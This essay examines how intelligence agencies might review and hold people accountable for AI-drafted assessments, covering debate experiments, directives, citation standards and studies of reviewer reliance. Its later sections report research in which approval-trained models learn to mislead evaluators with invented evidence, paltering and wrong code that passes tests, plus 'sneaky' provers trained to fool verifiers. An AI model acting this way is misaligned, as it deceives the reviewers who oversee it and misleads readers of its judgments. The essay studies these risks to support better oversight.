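|---|---|---|
| A notice closes part of the sea to shipping | 85% | 84% |
| New images show that the trucks have left | 50% | 51% |
| The intercepted call proves to be a hoax | 55% | 67% |
| Country A's foreign ministry denies planning a test | 69% | 58% |

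The reviewer first has to allow for chance. If single runs typically differ from the average by about 8 points, an average of 20 runs is uncertain by 8 divided by the square root of 20, or about 1.8 points. The difference between two such averages is uncertain by about 2.5 points, so a gap of less than 5 points could easily be due to chance.

The predictions about the notice and the trucks are therefore accurate, and the supervisor can pass them to readers as signs to watch for. The prediction about the call is wrong. The tool predicted that the call would matter a good deal, but the estimate hardly moved, probably because the press article carries the same rumor. The most worrying error is in the last row, where the tool predicted that the denial would have almost no effect, but it lowered the estimate by 12 points. An earlier experiment with invented facts showed that models tend to favor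 government sources, and here that tendency would give Country A an easy way to influence the assessment.

A reviewer can check some predictions without any outside information, because the predictions must be consistent with each other. Suppose the tool's current estimate is 70 percent. It puts the chance of a sea-closure notice next month at 40 percent and predicts that a notice would raise the estimate to 85 percent. It should then predict that the estimate would fall to 60 percent if no notice came, since 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70. If it instead predicts that the estimate would stay at 70, the average is 76, and at least one of its numbers must be wrong. A reviewer can check an analyst the same way, and the analyst may well fail, because people easily forget that the absence of an expected sign is also evidence.

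The full test is much harder to run on people. An analyst can predict the effect of a notice, but the agency then has to wait for a real notice or invent one for an exercise. By then other things will have changed, and the analyst may stick to the prediction to be consistent.

Passing the test shows that the tool's account of what would change the estimate is accurate, but the estimate may still be unsound because it responds to the wrong things. The drafters of the 2002 estimate could have passed by correctly predicting that no Iraqi denial would change their judgment, and that answer would have given a reviewer reason to worry. The test also covers only the evidence that a reviewer thinks to try, and a model that detects an artificial report may treat it differently from a real one.

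### Debate in place of a board

A board is strong because its members disagree with each other as well as with the author. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems could do something similar. Two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's errors, and then a judge who knows less than either model decides between them. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

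Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2024 on questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only the debate and the quotations that software had verified. With two answers to choose from, human judges picked the right one 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. When the judges were weaker language models, debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which eases the worry that skilled debaters would mislead them.

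A supervisor questioning a single drafting tool is in a situation closer to consultancy than to debate. In consultancy, one advisor argues for one answer and a judge asks questions. Julian Michael and colleagues compared the two in 2023, with people as the debaters and advisors. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent of the time after consultancies. In consultancy, an advisor arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent to point out omissions.

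Debate does not always help. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy when the advisor was assigned a side at random, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. In another version, several copies of a model discuss a question until they agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that most of the benefit came from taking a majority vote rather than from the discussion.

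The favorable results therefore come mainly from cases in which the debaters have read something that the judge has not. A busy supervisor reviewing a draft with 30 endnotes is in a similar position to that judge. The supervisor could have one copy argue that the trucks mean a launch and another that they mean an engine test, and require each to quote the reports. Assigning the sides guarantees that one copy argues for the unpopular view. In September 2002, whether anyone did so depended on an analyst having time to join a footnote.

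But the stories in these experiments contained the answer, and the file on Country A may not. Two copies of a model would also share any presumption from their training, so they might debate the trucks while both assuming that Country A prepares for launches as it did two years ago. An agency could use models from different companies, or give each debater a different agency's reports. A real board still brings in people who know things that aren't in any file, such as a collector who remembers that the officer on the call has been wrong before.

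## Who answers for an AI-written judgment

An analyst who must defend a draft before a board knows in advance that questions will come, and so has a reason to prepare. The board can send the draft back for correction, and if the judgment later proves badly wrong, the agency knows who made it, so errors have consequences for the analyst. This accountability may improve the judgment behind an explanation, though it doesn't make the explanation true. Psychologists have studied when it improves judgment.

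### When the prospect of questions helps

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. In a typical experiment, researchers give two groups the same task, tell only one group that it will have to explain its answers, and compare the results.

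The timing of accountability matters a good deal. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock had people read the evidence from a murder case in different orders and judge whether the defendant was guilty. People gave too much weight to whatever they read first, unless they were told beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them after they had read the evidence did not help. The early warning apparently changed how people took in the evidence, which a later warning could not do.

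The effect of having to answer for a judgment also depends on whether people know their audience's views. In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on controversial policies. People who knew the politics of the person they would answer to moved toward that person's position. Those who did not know considered more sides of the question, unless they had already committed themselves. Then they mostly argued for what they had said.

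Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people learn, before they form a view, that they will answer to someone whose opinion they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their view. These conditions are rather narrow, and outside them accountability may do nothing or do harm. In some experiments it made people give more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they wanted to show that they had considered everything.

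A board is usually well informed and entitled to question the analyst. But the analyst has already written down a position by the time the board meets, so most of the benefit has to come from the analyst knowing about the meeting while reading the file. If the front office has made it known that it expects a missile test this spring, the analyst also knows which answer will please and, going by the research, will probably conform.

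Boards mostly examine how analysts reached a judgment, since the outcome is not yet known. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) tested whether this is the best form of accountability by randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their methods, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered only for methods. However, forecasters who answered for methods shared more useful knowledge with other people. Participants also received regular feedback on how they had done, which an analyst working on a foreign government's secrets can't count on.

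Human accountability can also be weaker in practice than on paper. In 2005 the Washington Post reported that two Army analysts whose work had supported the mistaken view of Iraq's aluminum tubes had received performance awards in each of the previous three years.

If an agency told a drafting tool that a board would question its work, the draft might well improve, because instructions change what models write. Reviewers could test this by running the tool 20 times with the warning and 20 times without it. They can't predict the result from the experiments on people, because those concern people who want to avoid looking foolish, while the model responds to the warning in whatever way its training makes likely.

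### The board's third question

Suppose that the tool has drafted the assessment of Country A and put the chance of a test at 70 percent, and that the board asks three questions:

1. How old are the satellite images?
2. Could the intercepted call and the press article be repeating the same rumor?
3. Fuel trucks would also be there for an engine test, so why 70 percent and not 50?

Anyone can answer the first question from the endnote. The second needs someone who knows where the two sources work, or whom to phone. The third is about how the author weighed the evidence, and anyone answering it properly must either defend the number or lower it. Who can do that depends on whether the agency treats the tool as an instrument, a source or an analyst.

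### AI as an instrument

The official US position is that AI is an instrument and that the staff who use it remain responsible. ODNI's Directive 505, signed in January 2025, says that staff "shall be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI recommendations or findings when appropriate. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can meet Directives 203 and 206, and must keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Recipients should be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example through a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

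The directive also requires agencies to be able to audit their AI, to do so periodically, and to have a process "for identifying accountability" when a system gives inaccurate or unexpected output. These requirements would help an investigation after a failure, but they don't name an accountable person in advance, so nobody has to read the file on Country A with the board's questions in mind. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

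Whether the directive still stands is less simple than it looks. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden administration's memo on the same subject, National Security Memorandum 25, along with "associated guidance". Directive 505 cites the older memo as one of the policies it advances, and some of its provisions have no content without it:

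| Provision of Directive 505 | Does it rely on the rescinded memo? |
|---|---|
| Staff stay accountable and can reject AI findings | No |
| AI must help staff meet Directives 203 and 206 | No |
| Audits, a register of models, notice to recipients | No |
| Assessments of a system's impact | Yes |
| Banned uses and minimum practices for managing risk | Yes, though ODNI can add its own |

The parts of the directive that matter here probably remain in force. A strict reader could argue that the whole directive was "associated guidance", but that seems unlikely. ODNI issued it partly under a federal law that, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires the director to maintain AI policies for the agencies. ODNI also kept the directive on its official list after the new memo. An unofficial list, FAS's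 *Intelligence Community Directives*, marks several other directives as withdrawn or rescinded but not this one.

They may change. The June memo gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, and agencies must then bring their own rules into line with it. ODNI was already working on a framework to speed up AI adoption, mainly for cybersecurity and other technical tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

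The memo's accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable for keeping AI free of censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but not for whether a judgment had enough support. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memo in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen describes accountability as anchored in the existing chain of command, and Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change. The chain of command settles who is legally responsible, but the head of an agency is among the people least able to explain why the estimate for Country A is 70 percent.

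Under this arrangement the analyst faces the board. If the analyst used the tool to find reports and then weighed them alone, the third question is no harder than before. If the tool did the weighing, the analyst can either admit that the number came from the tool or make up a defense on the spot, which may be a good argument but doesn't explain how the number arose. The right to reject a finding helps only an analyst who can see that the finding is wrong, and the directive can't give analysts that ability. Experiments on how much people rely on AI advice also give reason to doubt that analysts will use the right often.

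### AI as a source

Another set of rules treats the AI tool as something to cite. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which ODNI signed on December 2, 2024, sets rules for citing public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence. It replaced an unpublished 2017 version, Federal News Network reported. It applies to assessments that draw on every kind of source as well as to open-source reports. Pangea Research notes in its guide to the standard that the 2017 version did not mention AI and that the new one sets the first citation requirements for it.

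The aim is to let a reader judge what the tool contributed. The checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* tells analysts to record:

- the name of the tool or system
- figures for its performance
- where its training data came from
- the model version and any settings that matter

Performance figures are most useful for software with a narrow task. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of the satellite images that contain fuel trucks and 5 percent of those that don't. If only 20 images in 1,000 contain trucks, about 27 percent of its flags will be right. A reader who sees "software identified fuel trucks" therefore needs to know whether a specialist also checked the images.

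Nobody can report a comparable figure for how often a drafting tool is right about secret missile programs. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, an account of the standard by the data company Babel Street, gives an example descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names a platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader learns how somebody obtained the text but not how reliable it is, which is what a descriptor is meant to show. The example also omits the model version, and the same prompt could give a different report next month.

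It is also unclear whether the standard covers the CIA's planned AI coworkers. MeriTalk reports that it applies to products including all-source assessments, but the standard is about citing open and commercial material. The published accounts don't settle whether an agency's own model needs an endnote when it summarizes a classified satellite report.

Citing the tool for a judgment has a more basic problem. A human source has usually seen or heard something the analyst has not, whereas a model that has read three reports on Country A can draw only on those reports and general knowledge from its training. Suppose an analyst reads the three reports and arrives at 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3, and the tool reads the same reports and also gives 70 percent. If the analyst counts the tool's estimate as a fourth, independent source of the same strength, the odds become 49 to 9, or 84 percent,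 and the judgment moves from "likely" to "very likely" without any new evidence.

The standard has a rule that would prevent this if analysts applied it to models. According to Pangea Research, when a provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data, where it is kept, and what anyone has changed or added. A drafting tool is also a provider that is not the original source. The endnote for the fuel trucks should cite the satellite report, and a separate note should state that a model summarized it.

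In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, three former national security officers, O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, take the comparison with sources further. They want organizations to run AI as a case officer runs a human agent. Two of them once handled well-placed sources whose reports checked out for months. But both sources had learned what their handlers wanted and were filling gaps with inference, so their reports were fluent but wrong in some important places.

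Based on this experience, they advise users to choose a model for its record on the particular task, and to ask what a skeptic would say before asking what to do. They recommend recording, after each use, the question the user needed answered, the exact prompt, the output, which parts of it have support, what the user believes, what the user did, and later how the analysis held up. They advise vetting the model again as a new source whenever the company updates it, since "prior reliability does not transfer automatically". They also advise users to stop using a model that has made a serious error nobody can explain.

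Much of this is sound, and the rule about updates is stricter than what most organizations do. The last entry in the record is the most valuable, because it would gradually build the track record that a drafting tool lacks. The comparison fails in places. O'Neil and colleagues write that the tool never expresses uncertainty, but this is no longer true of every model, since some now decline most questions they can't answer. O'Neil and colleagues would also let AI collect and summarize, but say it can't reliably interpret. They offer little evidence for this, and a tool that drafts key judgments is already interpreting.

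On the third question, if AI is treated as a source, its handler has to answer to the board. This works fairly well with a human agent, because the officer can explain how the agent heard about the cancelled leave and can ask again at the next meeting. A model's handler can also ask again, but will get an explanation composed for the occasion. The handler can instead test how the estimate changes when evidence is removed. If removing the satellite report lowers the estimate from 70 to 48 percent, the handler can at least tell the board that this report accounts for the whole gap between 50 and 70. Whether the report should carry that much weight is a matter of judgment, and O'Neil and colleagues agree that a person has to take responsibility for it.

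### AI as an analyst

No public US rule provides for the board to question the tool, though perhaps the board should if the tool weighed the evidence. Directive 505 rules out the part that would matter most, which is passing responsibility to the tool. Few people openly argue for questioning the tool. Even the CIA, which calls its planned assistants coworkers, says they won't do the analysts' thinking.

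If intelligence is a delegation, as Martin describes it, the customer already accepts judgments they could not have made. One could still extend this to say that an agency may delegate in turn to whatever does the work best, and that the board should then question whoever or whatever did the work. Martin's premise doesn't require this extension, but it weakens the objection that nobody should rely on work they can't repeat.

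The tool might even give the best answer to the third question. If allowed to run tests, it could report within minutes how the estimate changes without the trucks, without the call, or with an engine test described as routine at that site. The board could have somebody repeat the runs, so the tool's answer would be easier to check than most analysts' answers.

The rest of accountability applies less well to a model. If the board persuades an analyst that the engine test deserved more weight, the analyst will probably remember this next time. A model corrected on this point in one session will make the same mistake in the next unless somebody changes its instructions, files or training. Such a change, good or bad, reaches every copy of the model at once, which talking to analysts cannot do.

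An agency can withdraw a model that fails, which protects future readers just as moving a poor analyst to other work does. But penalties for error are also supposed to make people careful beforehand, and there is no good evidence that the prospect of withdrawal makes a model more careful. The penalty could instead fall on the company that supplies the model. Under the June memo, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that AI should be reliable. That gives suppliers a reason to care about general performance. But a supplier without access to the classified file on Country A can't answer for a single estimate in it.

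### Keeping a record of what the AI did

Somebody will need to know what the AI contributed to a judgment. In June 2026, a researcher at the National Intelligence University made five recommendations in the CIA's journal. Products should separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts. Agencies should insist on dissent and alternative analysis, use several models so that the outputs don't all favor one answer, and train analysts in the weaknesses of AI. They should also keep audit logs and hold reviews when an AI-derived judgment turns out wrong. The Cipher Brief, in its case for reform, calls for similar records, along with the reasons for choosing a particular model. It considers Directive 505 helpful but says the directive leaves the standards for technology, data and tradecraft poorly connected.

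For Country A, such a record might read:

> An AI tool drafted the second and third paragraphs from the three cited reports and proposed an engine test as the alternative. It estimated 78 percent, which the analyst lowered to 70 percent because the images are seven weeks old. The prompts, the tool's working text and the model version are on file.

This is more than most readers get today. The board learns that a person changed the number and why, and it can ask a better third question, namely why the age of the images was worth 8 points.

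But the same researcher argues that generative AI has its greatest effect earlier, on how analysts frame a problem and which options occur to them. If so, marking the sentences that AI wrote will miss much of its influence. Suppose the tool's first summary called the location "the launch site", and the analyst then spent a week asking when the launch would come. If the analyst wrote every word of the final product, a record of AI-written text would be empty. A full log would contain the summary, and a patient investigator might notice its influence, but the analyst could report that influence only if they had noticed it themselves.

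Records also can't respond to questions. An investigator can use them to reconstruct an error afterward, but someone still has to decide beforehand whether the judgment is good enough to send.

### A sponsor who cannot follow the work

Theoretical computer science has met the same difficulty. STOC, one of its leading conferences, requires each submission for 2027 to come with a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says it requires the video because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they put their names on public submissions and may submit no more than five.

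An intelligence agency could copy this fairly directly. Before an AI-written assessment goes out, a named sponsor would explain it to a reviewer without the tool at hand. A live session would be better than a video, since a sponsor can rehearse a presentation but rehearsal tends not to prepare them for the third question.

The limit on submissions may matter as much as the explanation. A sponsor who reads 30 cited sources at five minutes each spends two and a half hours on one product, and so can finish three in a full working day. A tool can draft hundreds in that time. Without a limit, a manager could end up sponsoring far more judgments than anyone could read.

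Mathematics differs from intelligence in an important way, because a computer can check a proof line by line, and a proof that passes is correct even if its author doesn't understand it. The explanation then serves other purposes, such as teaching. No program can certify that Country A will likely test a missile, so review has to rely on people who understand the argument. A sponsor's failure to follow the argument is therefore a more serious defect in intelligence than in mathematics.

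Even a sponsor who can't follow the work is someone to phone, someone Congress can summon, and someone with a reason to refuse to sign. But the agency may get somebody to blame and little else. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a human operator can similarly end up absorbing the blame for a system they had little control over. An analyst who must sign 40 AI drafts a day is in that position, and the accountability research suggests that such an analyst will put effort into defensible paperwork.

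A sponsor can be useful without following every step if they have tested the tool and are open about what the tests covered. If asked why the estimate is 70 percent and not 50, the sponsor might reply: "I can't tell you how the tool got the number. Without the trucks, it gives 48. I asked an imagery specialist about an engine test, and she thinks the new construction doesn't fit one. I'd defend anything from 60 to 75." The board can question every part of that answer, and can still decide it isn't good enough for a decision about war. If the sponsor can only say that the tool is usually right, the board should send the draft back.

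## How explanations affect the people who review them

A board can also be wrong to send a draft back. Reviewers show overreliance when they accept an author's unsound judgment and underreliance when they reject a sound one. A more persuasive author tends to reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, so an explanation helps reviewers only if it increases their acceptance of sound judgments more than their acceptance of unsound ones.

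Suppose supervisors review 100 AI drafts, of which 60 are sound and 40 are not. With invented counts, three ways of presenting the drafts might compare like this:

| What the supervisors see | Sound drafts accepted (of 60) | Unsound drafts accepted (of 40) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment alone | 36 | 16 | 52 | 60 |
| A persuasive explanation | 48 | 28 | 76 | 60 |
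| An informative explanation | 48 | 10 | 58 | 78 |

With the persuasive explanation, supervisors accept 76 drafts instead of 52, and they would probably say they trust the tool more. But they release 12 more sound drafts and 12 more unsound ones, so they are right no more often than before. An agency that measured only trust would count the explanation as a success.

Most experiments on how explanations affect reviewers use questions with known answers, so researchers can treat right answers as sound judgments and wrong answers as unsound ones. Intelligence reviewers rarely know the answer, so they first have to agree on which drafts are sound.

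### How far reviewers agree about human-written reports

ODNI's evaluators score products with a guide that describes several levels of quality for each tradecraft standard. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use this guide to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters had or were working toward advanced humanities degrees, had experience grading essays, and received two hours of training with practice reports.

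The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The value was 0.366 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual convention, 0.608 for the average score of three raters, and 0.897 for the average of all 15.

Averaging helps because one rater's leniency partly cancels another's severity. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* raters as *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.366, this is 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to the measured values. A supervisor who reviews the Country A assessment alone is a single rater, with reliability at the low end of this range, so another supervisor might well have sent the same draft back.

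But errors that all the raters share do not cancel, so fifteen raters who follow the same guide may agree closely and still be wrong about which reports are good. Marcoci and colleagues' raters complained that the guide rewarded "box-ticking", such as headings that separated facts from assumptions, even when the content was weak. One had seen a report score highly without answering the question. Another pointed out that an analyst who gave a probability with no explanation could score better than one who explained it badly. Scores for accurate judgments were also only weakly related to scores on the other standards.

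Experienced officials might agree with one another more than these raters did, but real reports are also harder to judge than self-contained exercises. In the journal editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Mandel and Tetlock argue that the agencies should scientifically test their methods for improving analysis. Such tests are more urgent now that people can use a model to produce, with almost no effort, the headings, labels and confidence phrases that earn credit under the guide.

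### What explanations and sources do to readers of AI answers

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more would have improved their results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. On these tasks, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI even when it was wrong.

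In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions in which explanations did reduce overreliance. Their participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, and the researchers varied how hard the mazes and the explanations were. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort of trusting it, so an explanation can help if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. An endnote citing one page of a satellite report makes checking that easy for a supervisor, unlike a long essay on Country A's missile program.

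In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with an AI answer that was right half the time. Some of the AI's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
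|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

The last column averages over right and wrong AI answers. Accuracy is low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The explanation made people agree more with both kinds of answer, and their accuracy rose only slightly. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

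These sources were real and mostly accurate, which makes sourcing look better than it generally is, since many AI citations do not support the sentences they accompany. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but did not open them. This difference may be partly because the people who opened sources were more careful to begin with.

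Participants also reported whether they would ask a follow-up question. When the AI was wrong, they said they would in 65 percent of cases if it gave no explanation or sources, but in only 28 percent if it gave an explanation. This may be the study's most worrying result for an agency that relies on questioning to find weak judgments, because reviewers may never ask the question that would expose the weakness in a draft with a smooth explanation.

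Visible contradictions had the opposite effect. One explanation gave "yes" as the answer to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it did not. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an agency should be wary of software that removes inconsistencies from a draft before the supervisor sees it.

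### Arguments on both sides, and errors of omission

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not check the answers themselves. High school graduates judged AI solutions to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

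With no explanation, participants accepted 60 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones. When they saw the model's full stated reasoning, they accepted 75 percent of right answers and still accepted 54 percent of wrong ones. With a one-sided argument for the answer, they accepted 74 percent of right answers and 58 percent of wrong ones. With arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68 percent of right answers and 47 percent of wrong ones. Only this last format clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers compared with no explanation.

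The paper's summary describes stated reasoning as persuasive but not informative, which goes further than these figures support, because people who saw it accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The advantage of two-sided arguments is also uncertain. Each format had 25 participants, or about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven points. The result still fits Directive 203's requirement to weigh alternatives, and it suggests that the drafting tool should present the case for an engine test as well as for a launch.

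Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterward, and the lowest to the AI's own reasoning. Readers' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Omissions are especially hard for readers to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI judgment about a moral situation, with reasoning that contained either one planted flaw or none. People reported an error in 69 percent of cases with a contradiction and 66 percent with an invented detail, but only 39 percent with a missing key step. They also reported errors in about 16 percent of the explanations with no planted flaw. Confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by roughly 40 percent compared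 with neutral wording, though it did not change how much people said they trusted the system.

AI models given the same task also missed omissions more often than other flaws, so adding a second model as a checker may not solve the problem. In an assessment of Country A, the omitted step could be the sentence explaining that the call and the article come from the same command. The supervisor would have to notice that it was missing, even though the text read well without it.

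Reviewing a draft also involves judging its quality, and a study of people screening entries to an MIT competition for social projects comes closer to that task. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, AI recommendations without explanations improved the evaluators' decisions. When the AI added a narrative explanation, the evaluators followed its advice more often but did not make better decisions.

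### Studies in intelligence settings

Few studies have examined intelligence work itself, but their results are somewhat more encouraging. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports experiments from a fellowship at the National Intelligence University, conducted before current language models existed. Experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI system's recommendations were more explainable. They said they relied more on such recommendations, but their decisions did not show greater reliance. If they became more accurate without following the AI more often, they were probably better at choosing when to follow it.

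Hood also found that professionals did better when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. An agency could easily offer supervisors that choice. The finding about reported reliance suggests that a survey asking supervisors how much they depend on the drafting tool would give unreliable answers.

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people 50 news articles and questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. A randomly chosen half could use an AI tool that searched and summarized the articles and labeled names and places. Under time pressure, the AI users produced better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in their sources than the other participants. This is reassuring about AI as a research aid, but the participants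 wrote their own assessments rather than reviewing an AI's.

An agency could run the missing experiment on old reports. It would plant defects in some AI drafts, give supervisors versions with and without endnotes, stated reasoning or opposing arguments, and record which drafts they released. Endnotes help if supervisors who have them release fewer defective drafts without holding back many more sound ones.

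### Models trained to win approval

The experiments so far treat explanations as fixed, but developers train models partly on what people approve of. In the usual method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the model can get a higher score by sounding right.

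In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can lead models to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

After the training, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. In two versions of the reading task, which used different sources of ratings, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent and from 47 to 70 percent. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30 to 48 percent.

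The trained models made their wrong answers more consistent and invented more convincing evidence for them. Their faulty programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether their answers were correct, the models misled evaluators far less often.

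The conditions made misleading people fairly easy. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, too little time to read it all, and ten minutes for a program. The programming reward came from two simple automatic tests instead of people's ratings, though the tests were chosen because they resembled what evaluators did. The models were also tiny by current standards. A supervisor with an afternoon and the original reports should do better, but supervisors may not have that long. The Cipher Brief points out that analysts can now receive machine-generated correlations in seconds but wait hours or days for others to validate the sources and approve the product. That delay will put managers under pressure to shorten review.

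Later work is consistent with this result. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that approval training raised the share of answers with top marks from evaluators to more than 80 percent, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. "Satellite images show fuel trucks at the site" would be paltering if the author knew the images were seven weeks old and left that out. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) offers a theory of why the change may be sudden. If persuasive arguments can earn the same reward as correct ones, a small flaw in the reward can shift the model to a completely different style instead of making it slightly worse.

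People's ratings can also be arbitrary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one collection of human ratings received scores across the entire scale. It suggests that raters may have no real preference about routine answers. The disagreement among Marcoci and colleagues' raters was similar.

These results matter if an agency improves its drafting tool by training it on the most convenient data, which would be the record of which drafts supervisors released or the drafts' scores on ODNI's guide. A model trained on either would learn what gets through review. If drafts score higher for having headings and supervisors miss omissions, the model would tend to supply the headings and leave out whatever made a draft look weak. The approval rate would then rise, and the agency could easily mistake this for better analysis.

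### When the AI knows more than its reviewer

This problem grows with the gap in knowledge, but it does not affect all claims equally. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, a reviewer can search for a quotation in the cited report without knowing anything about missiles. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

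Checking other claims, such as the identification of the fuel trucks, takes the same skill the author used to make them. A longer explanation does little to help a supervisor who can't read the image. The supervisor needs another imagery specialist, and even a specialist may not be enough if the AI can read images better than any of them.

An intelligence forecast falls between these cases because it contains both kinds of claim. Any reader can check that the satellite report mentions fuel trucks, and a records search can show whether trucks preceded the last two launches. A reviewer can also check that the tool's probabilities are consistent with one another. But judging whether trucks, cancelled leave and new construction together justify 70 percent rather than 50 takes expertise.

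A sensible reviewer would therefore have the tool put as much of the argument as possible into claims that can be checked. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. It also tempts reviewers to accept the whole judgment because every part they can check is correct.

### Training models to write checkable arguments

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train this habit into a model at OpenAI. They used grade-school math problems and defined a checkable system by two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the model gives correct solutions and the checker accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects every wrong solution, even one designed to fool it.

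The training alternates between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover practices two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it earns them for wrong solutions that do.
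3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The sneaky role matters because a verifier that has seen only honest mistakes would be easy to fool. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to deceive and the helpful prover solved more problems. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although nobody had trained the prover on human ratings.

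When the researchers instead trained a model only to get correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by keeping solutions readable a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the tax in that experiment at about 20 percentage points (60 percent accuracy compared with 80).

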